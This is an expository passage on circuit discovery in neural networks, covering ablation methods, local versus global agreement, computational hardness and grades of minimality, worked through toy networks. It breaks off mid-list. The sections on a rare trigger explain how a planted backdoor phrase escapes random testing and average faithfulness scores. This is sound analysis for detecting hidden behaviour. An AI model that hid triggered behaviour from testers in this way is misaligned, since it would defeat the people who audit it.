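# Minimal circuits in neural networks: agreement on every input and agreement on particular inputs

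## Background: networks, circuits and hard search problems

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that does, on its own, what the whole network does on some task or set of inputs. Researchers look for circuits because trained networks are so large that a person can read every number in one and still not know why a given input leads to a given output. If a few dozen parts are enough to produce a behaviour, researchers can study those and ignore the rest. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and much of it is the search problem of finding a small set of parts that suffices. The difficulty of the search depends heavily on how many inputs the set has to cover.

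Researchers found the first circuits by hand. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the word "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and co-workers automated the search with a pruning procedure called ACDC. Exact definitions came later, when Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, stated the search as two mathematical problems, one for a single input and one for every possible input, and proved both hard. They studied many more variants in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Hadad, Katz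 and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, built search algorithms that produce circuits with proofs of agreement.

### A network as a graph

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest network to reason about. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and every neuron in one layer is connected to every neuron in the next. Each connection has a number called its weight, and each neuron has a number called its bias. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and the bias, and applies the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. The last neuron instead applies a step function, which outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network gives a yes-or-no answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same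 definition, but its step function outputs 1 when the sum is exactly zero, whereas the hardness proofs for circuits need it to output 0.

Seen as a graph, each neuron is a node and each connection is an edge. Here is a network small enough to compute by hand, with two inputs x₁ and x₂ (each 0 or 1), three hidden neurons and one output:

- a = relu(x₁ + x₂)
- b = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- c = relu(1), with both incoming weights zero and a bias of 1
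- output = step(a − 2b + c − 1)

On the input (1, 0), a is 1, b is relu(0) = 0 and c is 1. The final sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the output is 1. The other inputs work the same way:

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | c | Final sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Neuron c has the same value for every input and only cancels the output neuron's bias of −1, but it will complicate the discussion that follows.

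Language models are transformers, and their graphs usually have coarser nodes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe a transformer's central channel, the residual stream, as a shared memory from which each component takes its input and to which it adds its output. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are small multilayer perceptrons, transform the information at each position. The usual graph has one node per head and one per MLP block, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that additions stay in the stream, so even components many layers apart have an edge between them, and the number of edges is large. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but the graph that ACDC prunes has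 about 32,000 edges. *MechRL* (2026) treats the level of detail as a modelling choice, and other researchers split heads into their separate inputs or MLP blocks into single neurons, so a circuit's size means little unless the graph is specified.

### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit C is a subgraph of the network M. In a multilayer perceptron, it consists of some of the neurons, always including the input and output neurons, and all connections among them.

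Choosing C does not by itself define a computation, because neurons in C receive numbers from neurons outside C, and those numbers must be specified. Hadad and colleagues therefore write the circuit's output as f_C(x | C̄ = α), where x is the input, C̄ is everything outside the circuit and α is the list of values used in its place. The same circuit may compute a different function if α changes, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) always evaluates a circuit together with a stated replacement rule. Removing a part's contribution by replacing its values is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it.

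Zero ablation sets the missing values to 0. It is the easiest option and the closest to deleting the parts. Wang and colleagues objected that 0 is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a kind of hidden bias. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. Neuron c is a hidden bias of this kind. Setting it to 0 makes the final sum a − 2b − 1, which is never positive, so the network outputs 0 on every input.

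Mean ablation replaces a part's value with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original two. The average then keeps the information that a name belongs in this spot, but not which name. However, an average can be a value that the network never produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the example of activations (the values that components output) that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. In the small network, b averages 0.25 over the four inputs, though it is only ever 0 or 1. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats an older complaint that mean ablation can also remove variation that the model depends on, but uses the method anyway, arguing that it yields more complete circuits than the alternative.

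That alternative is resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a run on a different input, so every replacement is a value that really occurs. However, it requires suitable other inputs, and the result can depend on which ones are used. Suppose the circuit keeps a and c, drops b, and has to match the network on (1, 0), where the right output is 1. With b at 0 the final sum is 1, and with b at its mean it is 0.5, so the circuit passes both times. If b comes from the input (1, 1), the sum is −1 and the circuit fails. If the replacement comes from one of the four inputs at random, the circuit is right three times out of four. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that, in general, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions.

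Resample ablation is one use of patching, the broader technique of copying activations from one run into another. Experimenters typically do a "clean" run on the original prompt, a "corrupt" run on an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information, and a third run that repeats one of these with some activations copied from the other. Copying corrupt values into the clean run tests whether a part is necessary, and copying clean values into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that a part can be critical for the task and yet have the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing and the experimenter misses it. Hadad and colleagues object that any such test covers a finite sample of replacement values, and that a slight change in those values can break a circuit that passed.

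These choices can change the results considerably. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The score measures how strongly the circuit favors the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's result. The original score was 87%. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads pushed the median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the model did. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the type of ablation can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

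A toy example from Miller and colleagues shows why nobody can settle this by finding the "correct" ablation. It uses a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training, so its true algorithm is known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the graph carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information, so the edge belongs to the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the edge can be left out. Earlier work had criticized three automated methods for missing edges of this kind, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues ran all three on edges and compared the results with the resample circuit, each method recovered it perfectly.

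Neuron c is a small example of the same case. It is necessary under zero ablation but not under the other two. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether we count supplying that constant as part of the circuit's task.

### Why researchers want small circuits

Every network is a circuit of itself and always agrees with itself, so a circuit is informative only when it leaves out most of the network. Adolfi and colleagues list the uses a small circuit would have. It is a short description of how the network produces a behaviour, and running it alone predicts what the network will do. If the circuit has no spare parts, removing any part breaks it, so an engineer knows where to intervene.

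The last benefit is limited, because the full network may still work after a change that breaks the circuit. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name only when the heads that normally do so are removed. Hadad and colleagues describe the link between small size and ease of understanding as a convention in the literature. The convention is reasonable, but nobody has shown that 20 neurons with tangled connections are easier to understand than 40 in a tidy arrangement.

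### Hard search problems

The small network has three hidden neurons, so there are 2³ = 8 possible circuits, and trying them all takes a minute. With 300 hidden neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any usable method has to avoid checking most of them, and complexity theory studies when that is possible.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For example, checking a guest list for duplicates by comparing every pair of names takes polynomial time, because doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Trying every subset of the guests takes more than polynomial time, because each extra guest doubles the work. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, and "tractable" usually means that a problem is in P.

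NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is the clique problem, which appears repeatedly in proofs about circuits. It can be pictured as asking whether 200 party guests include 20 who all know one another. Finding such a group may take a lot of work, but if someone provides 20 names, there are only 190 pairs to check. It is standard to phrase problems this way, as yes-or-no questions with a size limit. Barceló and colleagues explain that if the yes-or-no version is hard, finding the best solution is hard too.

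A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. One example is the question of whether a party has no group of 20 guests who all know one another. A single such group proves that the answer is "no", while confirming a "yes" seems to require ruling out every group of 20. The question of whether a given circuit matches its network on all inputs is also in coNP, because one input where they differ proves that the answer is "no".

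A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. Suppose the host wants 20 guests of whom no two have quarrelled. The host can draw a new chart that counts two people as acquainted whenever they have not quarrelled. Solving the acquaintance problem on this chart also solves the quarrel problem. A fast method for the acquaintance problem would therefore give a fast method for the quarrel problem, so if the quarrel problem is hard, the acquaintance problem is hard too. Hardness proofs for circuits use this reasoning by turning a problem already known to be hard, such as clique, into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the original problem has a solution.

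A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Clique is NP-complete, so a fast method for the party question could be translated into fast methods for drawing up exam timetables and loading lorries. Other complexity classes have complete problems in the same sense.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" An example is whether some suitcase of at most ten items will do for any weather on a trip. If each day can bring sun, rain or snow, a week has 2,187 possible weather sequences and four weeks have about 23 trillion, so even checking a given packing list is a large task. That check is itself a coNP question. Barceló and colleagues define Σ₂ᵖ as the class of problems that would be solvable in NP with instant answers to NP questions along the way. Asking for a small circuit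 that agrees with the network on every input has this form. Asking for one that agrees on a single input does not, because checking a candidate only requires running the circuit and the network once each.

All such hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance correctly unless P = NP. A particular trained network may still be easy, and programs for the best-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, often do well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, arguing that too little is known about trained networks to assume anything helpful about them. They grant that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and the claim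 that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones needs the stronger conjecture that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ.

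## Agreement on one input, on a set of inputs and on every input

How small a circuit can be depends on which inputs it has to get right. Adolfi and colleagues call these inputs the circuit's coverage and define the two extremes. Write M(x) for the network's output on an input x, and C(x) for the circuit's output under some fixed rule for replacing the missing parts. A local circuit satisfies C(x) = M(x) for one given x. A global circuit satisfies C(x) = M(x) for every possible x. (Their definition also lets a local circuit cover a finite set of known inputs, but the search problem they analyse takes only one.)

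In the local search problem, the searcher receives a network, an input x and a size limit u, and has to return a circuit of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none. In the global problem there is no x, and the circuit has to match the network on everything. Most published circuits fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Coverage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| One input x | C(x) = M(x) |
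| A finite list x₁, …, xₖ | C(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ) for each i |
| An average over a distribution D | C's average score on inputs drawn from D is within ε of M's |
| A continuous region Z | C(z) is within δ of M(z) for every z in Z |
| Every input | C(x) = M(x) for all x |

Hadad and colleagues define the region as every input within a small distance of one of a few given points. For an image network, the region contains every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from those of one of a few photographs. They worry that a circuit can match the network on a finite list of inputs but stop matching it after a tiny change to one of them. In their experiments on four image datasets, fewer than half of the circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs also matched it throughout the surrounding region.

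### What one kind of agreement implies about another

A global circuit passes every other test in the table. A circuit that matches the network throughout a region also matches it at the points in the middle of that region, and a circuit that matches on a list of inputs matches on each input in the list. None of these implications holds in reverse.

Two outputs can be within the tolerance δ of each other and still lead to different answers. Suppose the network's top answer scores γ higher than the runner-up. If each output number moves by at most δ, the gap shrinks by at most 2δ, so the answer stays the same as long as δ is less than γ/2. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition in a proof about language-model circuits.

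Averages imply much less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues treat a task as a distribution of prompts, and count a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most ε below the network's. They add that such a circuit is also faithful, to the same tolerance, on any subset of the prompts, even a single one. This does not follow. Take 1,000 prompts that the network gets right, and a circuit that gets ten of them wrong. Its accuracy is one percentage point lower overall, and 100 points lower on those ten. In general, if circuit and network disagree on a share ε of the distribution, they may disagree on a share ε/p of a subset that makes up a fraction p of it. Equal accuracy does not even guarantee agreement. If both are right on 90% of prompts but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20%. (The slip does not affect their theorem, which assumes the margin condition for every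 prompt in the distribution.)

Many researchers average a ratio instead of counting right answers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one and measure how much larger the right answer's lead over its rivals is on the clean prompt. This difference is Q_M in the network and Q_C in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness on the pair is Q_C/Q_M, and its error is the distance of that ratio from 1.

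Scores over many pairs can be averaged in two ways, by summing Q_M and Q_C separately before taking their ratio or by averaging the errors on each pair, and the results can disagree completely. If Q_M is 1 on each of two pairs, while Q_C is 0 on one and 2 on the other, the ratio of the sums is 2/2 = 1, a perfect score even though the circuit is wrong on both pairs. The average error is also 1, which is as bad as a circuit that does nothing. Wu and colleagues prefer to sum first because the error on a single pair becomes very large when Q_M is tiny. If Q_M is 0.01 and Q_C is 0.21, the two leads differ by only 0.2, but the error is 20. They found a sentence with an error of about 20 in a set where most sentences had low errors. This is a good reason to distrust the average error, but errors can still cancel in the sums. Neither number shows how the circuit does on a particular prompt, and Bayat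 Makou and colleagues repeat the warning that aggregate scores can hide failures on individual inputs.

### Local circuits do not add up to a global one

Finding a small local circuit for each input and joining them all does not always produce a global circuit. A network with two hidden neurons is a counterexample. Its input x is 0 or 1. Neuron a outputs x, neuron b always outputs 1, and the output is step(1 + 2a − 2b). At x = 0 the sum is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and at x = 1 it is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the network computes M(x) = x.

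There are four possible circuits. Under zero ablation they behave as follows:

| Hidden neurons kept | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = 1 | Outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 | Agrees with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | only at x = 1 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 1, 1 | only at x = 1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 | only at x = 0 |
| a and b | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | at both |

At x = 1 the smallest local circuit is empty because the output neuron's bias gives the right answer without any hidden neuron. At x = 0 the smallest local circuit is {b}. The union of these two circuits is {b}, which fails at x = 1. The only global circuit is {a, b}, and neuron a is in neither of the smallest local circuits.

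A vote among local circuits doesn't help either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract one circuit per example and build the task's circuit from the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. Here b appears in one of the two smallest circuits, so a threshold of 50% or lower gives {b} and a higher one gives the empty circuit. Each of these is wrong on one of the inputs.

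Some definitions also require an unbroken path from input to output, which the empty circuit lacks. Adding a dummy neuron d with an outgoing weight of zero provides this path without changing any sum. Then {d} is one of the smallest circuits at x = 1, and its union with {b}, the circuit {b, d}, still gives the wrong answer at x = 1.

Joining the circuits fails because adding a part can break agreement. At x = 1, the empty circuit agrees, adding b breaks the agreement, and adding a as well restores it. Some tests of agreement, called monotone, rule this out.

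In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a set of input features locally sufficient for an input x if fixing those features at their values in x determines the output, whatever values the other features take. A set is globally sufficient if it is locally sufficient for every x. An output that is already determined stays determined when more features are fixed, so the union of one locally sufficient set for each input is always globally sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues adapted the local and global distinction from this kind of work to circuits, where this property does not hold.

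The problem also occurs outside toy networks and with methods other than zero ablation. Wu and colleagues replaced missing values with values from the corrupted prompt, and measured the error on one sentence in GPT-2 small as they added edges to the circuit. The error was 0.267 with only 31 edges and rose to around 80 in larger circuits. Part of that rise is again due to the small denominator. They also suggest that the 31-edge circuit computes a quite different function that happens to cross the network's function at this input. A larger circuit may therefore be closer to the network overall but further from it on that input.

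### A bound on size

A global circuit is at least as large as the smallest local circuit at each input. Let s(x) be the size of the smallest local circuit at x, and let G be any global circuit. G agrees with the network at every x, so it is also a local circuit at every x, and therefore |G| ≥ s(x) for all x. In the example above, the minimum local sizes are 0 and 1 and the global size is 2, so the inequality can be strict at every input.

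The smallest global circuit can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest local circuit for any input. For example, a network could have n binary inputs, one neuron aᵢ = xᵢ for each, and the output step(a₁ + … + aₙ), which is 1 if any xᵢ is 1 and 0 otherwise. When every xᵢ is 0, the empty circuit gives the correct output. Otherwise, one neuron whose value is 1 is enough. No local circuit needs more than one neuron, but a global circuit needs all n, because dropping aᵢ gives the wrong output when xᵢ is the only one equal to 1. Small local circuits are therefore no evidence that a small global circuit exists. The size of the smallest local circuit gives only a lower bound, so if one input requires 50 neurons, every global circuit has at least 50.

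*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports that circuits with 1.3% of a language model's connections recover, on average, about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Each question has its own circuit, so this is a much weaker result than finding one small circuit that works for every question.

The bound also applies only to the smallest circuits that exist, and a search may not find them. Wu and Barez compared circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Circuits found for one prompt at a time recovered less than half of the network's performance per prompt, while one circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% on the dataset. The opposite would be expected, since matching one prompt is the easier requirement. They attribute the result partly to noise in the scores used to rank edges, since much of that noise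 averages out over many prompts.

### A rare trigger

The next network has 20 binary inputs and two hidden neurons:

- a = x₁
- t = ReLU(x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 18)
- output = step(a + t)

The sum x₂ + … + x₂₀ has 19 terms, so it exceeds 18 only when all of them are 1. In that case t is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 or if all the other inputs are 1.

Deleting t leaves the circuit {a}, whose output is simply x₁. There are only two inputs on which t is not zero, and on one of them x₁ is 1 anyway, so the output doesn't change. That leaves a single input on which network and circuit differ: x₁ = 0 and everything else 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs in total, so the circuit agrees with the network on 99.9999% of them. (The example relies on the rule that a sum of exactly 0 gives the output 0. A bias of −½ on the output neuron would remove that dependence without changing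 any output.)

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random, each equally likely. One draw misses the trigger with probability 1 − 1/1,048,576, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.0095) ≈ 0.99.

The tester will almost certainly conclude that t does nothing. But if the two disagreed on 0.03% of inputs, or about 315 of them, 10,000 draws would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Finding no disagreement is therefore good evidence against widespread disagreement, though it does almost nothing to rule out a single input where they differ.

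More testing helps here because a computer can quickly run all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 binary inputs. With 60 binary inputs, checking a billion combinations per second would take more than 36 years. But someone who reads the weights can immediately see when t switches on. Networks of realistic size have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, so agreement on every input has to be proved from the network's structure.

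### What each coverage is good for

A local circuit is the natural choice for explaining one decision. Wu and Barez give the example of a medical system that decides whether a patient should have surgery. A clinician may want to know whether this decision depended on some irrelevant detail. The clinician can't learn that from an average over thousands of other patients, and a global circuit would include parts that played no role in this case.

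Agreement on one input is very easy to achieve. The empty circuit in the two-neuron example gets x = 1 right by always outputting 1, which doesn't explain why the network outputs 1 there. Patching from a contrasting input fixes this. If neurons outside the circuit take their values from a run on x = 0, a is replaced by 0 and b by 1. At x = 1, the empty circuit now gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and fails, while {a} gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and passes. The same happens at x = 0 with replacements from x = 1, so the smallest circuit is {a} both times. This is a much better explanation, because a is the neuron that carries the difference between the two inputs. The score that Wu and Barez use has the same effect, because a circuit that only reproduces the answer to the corrupted prompt gets zero. However, the explanation now depends on the contrast. The clinician learns why the system recommended surgery for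 this patient rather than for a particular altered version of this patient, which somebody has to choose.

A task, such as completing sentences with the right name, calls for a list or distribution of prompts, because no single prompt covers the task and a part that matters for one prompt may not matter for the next. Li and Subramani argue that most of a circuit's parts should recur across examples, since otherwise the combined circuit is too noisy to describe the task. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to write the examples, so a circuit for "name completion" is only a circuit for the sentences in the dataset. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which the well-known GPT-2 circuit for this task failed on some ordinary inputs.

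Ruling out hidden behaviour requires agreement on every input, or at least on every input that could reach the network. Somebody might train a network to behave normally unless a secret phrase appears, much as t stays at zero until its trigger appears. Measuring average agreement would hide this behaviour almost perfectly. Agreement throughout a region around known inputs rules it out only within that region, and the trigger may be far from any input the tester thought of.

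Adolfi and colleagues connect this to "interpretability illusions", cases where a circuit looks faithful on a dataset but is not faithful outside it. They think these illusions arise partly because finding small global circuits is computationally harder than finding small local ones, so the fast methods in use do not reach global agreement. That difficulty may well contribute, but it does not explain the trigger example, where a search that compares only four candidate circuits using random tests will still pick the wrong one.

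### Does "every input" ask for too much?

One objection to requiring agreement on every input is that almost all possible inputs are meaningless. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and nearly all of them look like static. Nobody trained the network on such images or cares what it outputs for them. A global circuit must still reproduce all of those outputs, and may need many extra parts to do it.

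This objection is correct when the goal is to describe a task. A circuit for completing names need not match GPT-2 on recipes, let alone on random characters. One that matched it on every input would describe the whole network rather than the task.

The argument for excluding meaningless inputs is much less convincing when the aim is to rule out hidden behaviour. Whoever plants a trigger has good reason to pick a string that no ordinary user would type, so excluding meaningless inputs may exclude the trigger too. It is also hard to say exactly which inputs are meaningful. A dataset of typical examples doesn't define the full set, and including a region around each example still leaves out most of what people will type or photograph.

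A reasonable compromise is to state which inputs can occur and require agreement on all of them. Suppose that in the trigger network x₂ means "it is day" and x₃ means "it is night", so they are never both 1. Then x₂ + … + x₂₀ is at most 18, t is always 0, and {a} matches the network on every input that can occur. This one-line proof covers inputs that nobody tested, but it depends on the assumption about day and night. If a faulty sensor can report both at once, the trigger can occur and the circuit needs t again.

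## What "smallest" can mean

Many researchers look for "minimal" circuits, but the word has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. Their definitions work with any pass-or-fail test of agreement, whether it covers one input, a region or every possible input. From weakest to strongest:

- A quasi-minimal circuit passes the test and has at least one part whose removal makes it fail.
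- A single-removal minimal circuit passes, and removing any one part makes it fail.
- A subset-minimal circuit passes, and removing any non-empty set of parts makes it fail.
- A minimum circuit passes, and no circuit with fewer parts does.

(The published definition of subset-minimality leaves out "non-empty". Removing nothing never breaks a circuit, so read literally, no circuit would qualify.)

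Hadad and colleagues call minimum circuits "cardinally minimal" and single-removal minimal circuits "locally minimal". The word "locally" comes from optimization, where a local optimum is a solution that no small step improves. This meaning is unrelated to the "local" in "local circuit", so a global circuit can be locally minimal and a local circuit need not be.

Each grade implies the weaker ones. If someone could remove parts from a minimum circuit and still pass the test, the result would be a smaller passing circuit, so every minimum circuit is subset-minimal. A single part is also a set of parts, so every subset-minimal circuit is single-removal minimal. Such a circuit is quasi-minimal too, as long as it has any parts at all. (The empty circuit, which sometimes gets an input right, has no part to remove.)

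Quasi-minimality guarantees very little, since a circuit with one essential neuron and a million idle ones qualifies. Its main advantage is that a search can find such a circuit with few tests. An engineer needs at least single-removal minimality to know that every part matters, and a minimum circuit to get the shortest possible description.

### A network with every grade

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six nodes. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The nodes are:

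- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network computes x₂. A circuit passes if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs, with every missing node set to 0.

| Circuit | Nodes whose removal alone breaks it | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆ | all except v₆ | quasi-minimal |
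| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | all | single-removal minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | all | single-removal minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | all | subset-minimal |
| v₁ | v₁ | minimum |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Removing only v₁ changes the output to 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ changes it to x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the circuit fails if any one node is removed. Removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves {v₁}, which still outputs x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither node is enough alone and the empty circuit always outputs 0, so {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, although it is twice the size of {v₁}.

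Hadad and colleagues mistakenly present {v₁, …, v₅} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, with v₁ as its only essential node. Removing v₂ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₄ leaves x₁, so either removal breaks the circuit, as does removing v₃ or v₅. The pair v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, but single-removal minimality doesn't rule that out. To get an example that is only quasi-minimal, one has to add the idle node v₆.

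In this network, removing a node changes the output unless the node is always 0, so testing one node at a time shows that only v₆ can be removed. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 compute x₂. All 16 are quasi-minimal, eight are single-removal minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is minimum. "A minimal circuit" for this network could therefore mean any of the 16, which have between one and six nodes.

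Redundancy can prevent a network from meeting even the weakest grade, quasi-minimality. Suppose two neurons both copy a binary input x and feed step(h₁ + h₂). The full network isn't quasi-minimal, because removing either neuron alone doesn't break it.

### When testing one part at a time is enough

A test is monotone if a passing circuit never starts to fail when it gains parts. Under a monotone test, every single-removal minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a single-removal minimal circuit C still passed after losing some non-empty set S of its parts, it would also pass after losing just one part i of S, because C without i contains C without S and the test is monotone. But C fails when any single part is removed, so no such S exists.

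Confirming that a 30-part circuit is subset-minimal takes 30 tests if the test is monotone. Otherwise it may take one test for each non-empty set of parts, which is more than a billion tests.

Unfortunately, agreement under zero ablation is not monotone in general, as the earlier two-neuron example shows. Hadad and colleagues give a counterexample in which single-removal minimality also fails to imply subset-minimality. It has three hidden nodes and an input x between 0 and 1:

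- v₁ = relu(x)
- v₂ = relu(x)
- v₃ = x
- output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃

The network outputs x. The circuit {v₃} also outputs x, so it passes. Adding v₁ gives 2x, which fails, and adding v₂ as well gives x again. Removing any single node from the full network makes it fail, even though v₃ alone passes. Hadad and colleagues extend this to networks with m cancelling pairs, which have 2m + 1 hidden nodes. Each full network is single-removal minimal, so a single-removal minimal circuit can be arbitrarily many times larger than the smallest circuit that passes.

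Mean ablation has the same problem. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all three nodes average ½. The circuit {v₃} outputs ½ − ½ + x = x and passes, but {v₁, v₃} outputs x − ½ + x = 2x − ½ and fails.

Hadad and colleagues found a kind of test that is monotone under certain conditions. To pass, the circuit must match the network on every input in a region, whichever values the missing parts take from another input in that region or a larger region. If a circuit passes and a part is then restored, the larger circuit also passes as long as the value the restored part computes was already among the permitted replacements, because the smaller circuit has already passed with that value in place.

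The argument requires that values from different inputs combine freely. If v₁ can be 0.2 on one input and v₂ can be 0.9 on another, some input must produce both values. No input does this in the counterexample, because v₁ and v₂ are always equal. When all replacements come from the same input x′, {v₃} still passes, because the two replacements cancel. But {v₁, v₃} outputs x − x′ + x, so it fails whenever x′ differs from x, and the test is therefore not monotone for this network.

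Letting each replacement vary independently makes the test monotone here, but {v₃} then fails too, because v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.9 no longer cancel. Only the whole network passes, so the smallest passing circuit is three times as large as before, although monotonicity makes it easier to certify that a circuit is subset-minimal.

The assumption about combining values is even more restrictive in deeper networks. The first hidden layer determines the value of every neuron in the second, so combining first-layer values from one input with a second-layer value from another usually gives a combination that no input produces. Read literally, the assumption holds only if every neuron after the first hidden layer is constant over the region.

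Even when the test is monotone, a subset-minimal circuit can be much larger than a minimum one. Consider a network with 100 binary inputs, where each neuron aᵢ copies xᵢ, and b = relu(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99) is 1 only if all the inputs are 1. The output is step(a₁ + … + a₁₀₀ + 100b − 99.5), which is also 1 only if all the inputs are 1. The neuron b is enough by itself. The 100 neurons a₁, …, a₁₀₀ are also enough without b, but if any of them is removed too, the output is always 0. Under zero ablation, a circuit passes exactly when it contains b or all of the aᵢ, so the test is monotone. A search that removes b first will end with all 100 of the aᵢ, a subset-minimal circuit 100 times larger than the minimum.

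### The smallest subgraph and the smallest network

All four grades compare subgraphs of one network M. We can also ask how small any network that computes the same function as M could be, even if its weights and neurons differ from M's.

Suppose two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ both copy a binary input x, and the output is step(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). At x = 1 the sum is 0.5 and the output is 1. With either neuron at zero, the sum is −0.5 and the output is wrong, so the smallest circuit has two hidden neurons. But one neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 does the same job, since step(2h₁ − 1.5) gives the right answer for both inputs. (The choice of ablation matters here too. If h₂ always takes its value from a run on x = 1, then h₁ alone passes, because the replacement adds a constant 1, just as a larger bias would.)

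Under zero ablation, a circuit that agrees with M on every input is a network that computes M's function. The smallest equivalent network is therefore never larger than the smallest global circuit, and it may be much smaller.

The smaller network compactly describes what M computes, but a circuit is supposed to show how M computes it, so being smaller doesn't make the network a better explanation. The neuron with weight 2 does not exist in M, so nobody can monitor it or switch it off there. The smallest network is useful for running the function with little compute, but the smallest circuit is the one to look for when deciding which parts of M to study.

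### Compressing a network without changing its function

The smallest equivalent network is sometimes easy to find. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann solved the problem for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU. With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, restates Sussmann's result as four conditions. A network of this kind with fewer hidden neurons can compute the same function if and only if at least one of them holds:

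- A neuron has outgoing weight aᵢ = 0, so it contributes nothing.
- A neuron has incoming weight bᵢ = 0, so its contribution is a constant that the output bias can absorb.
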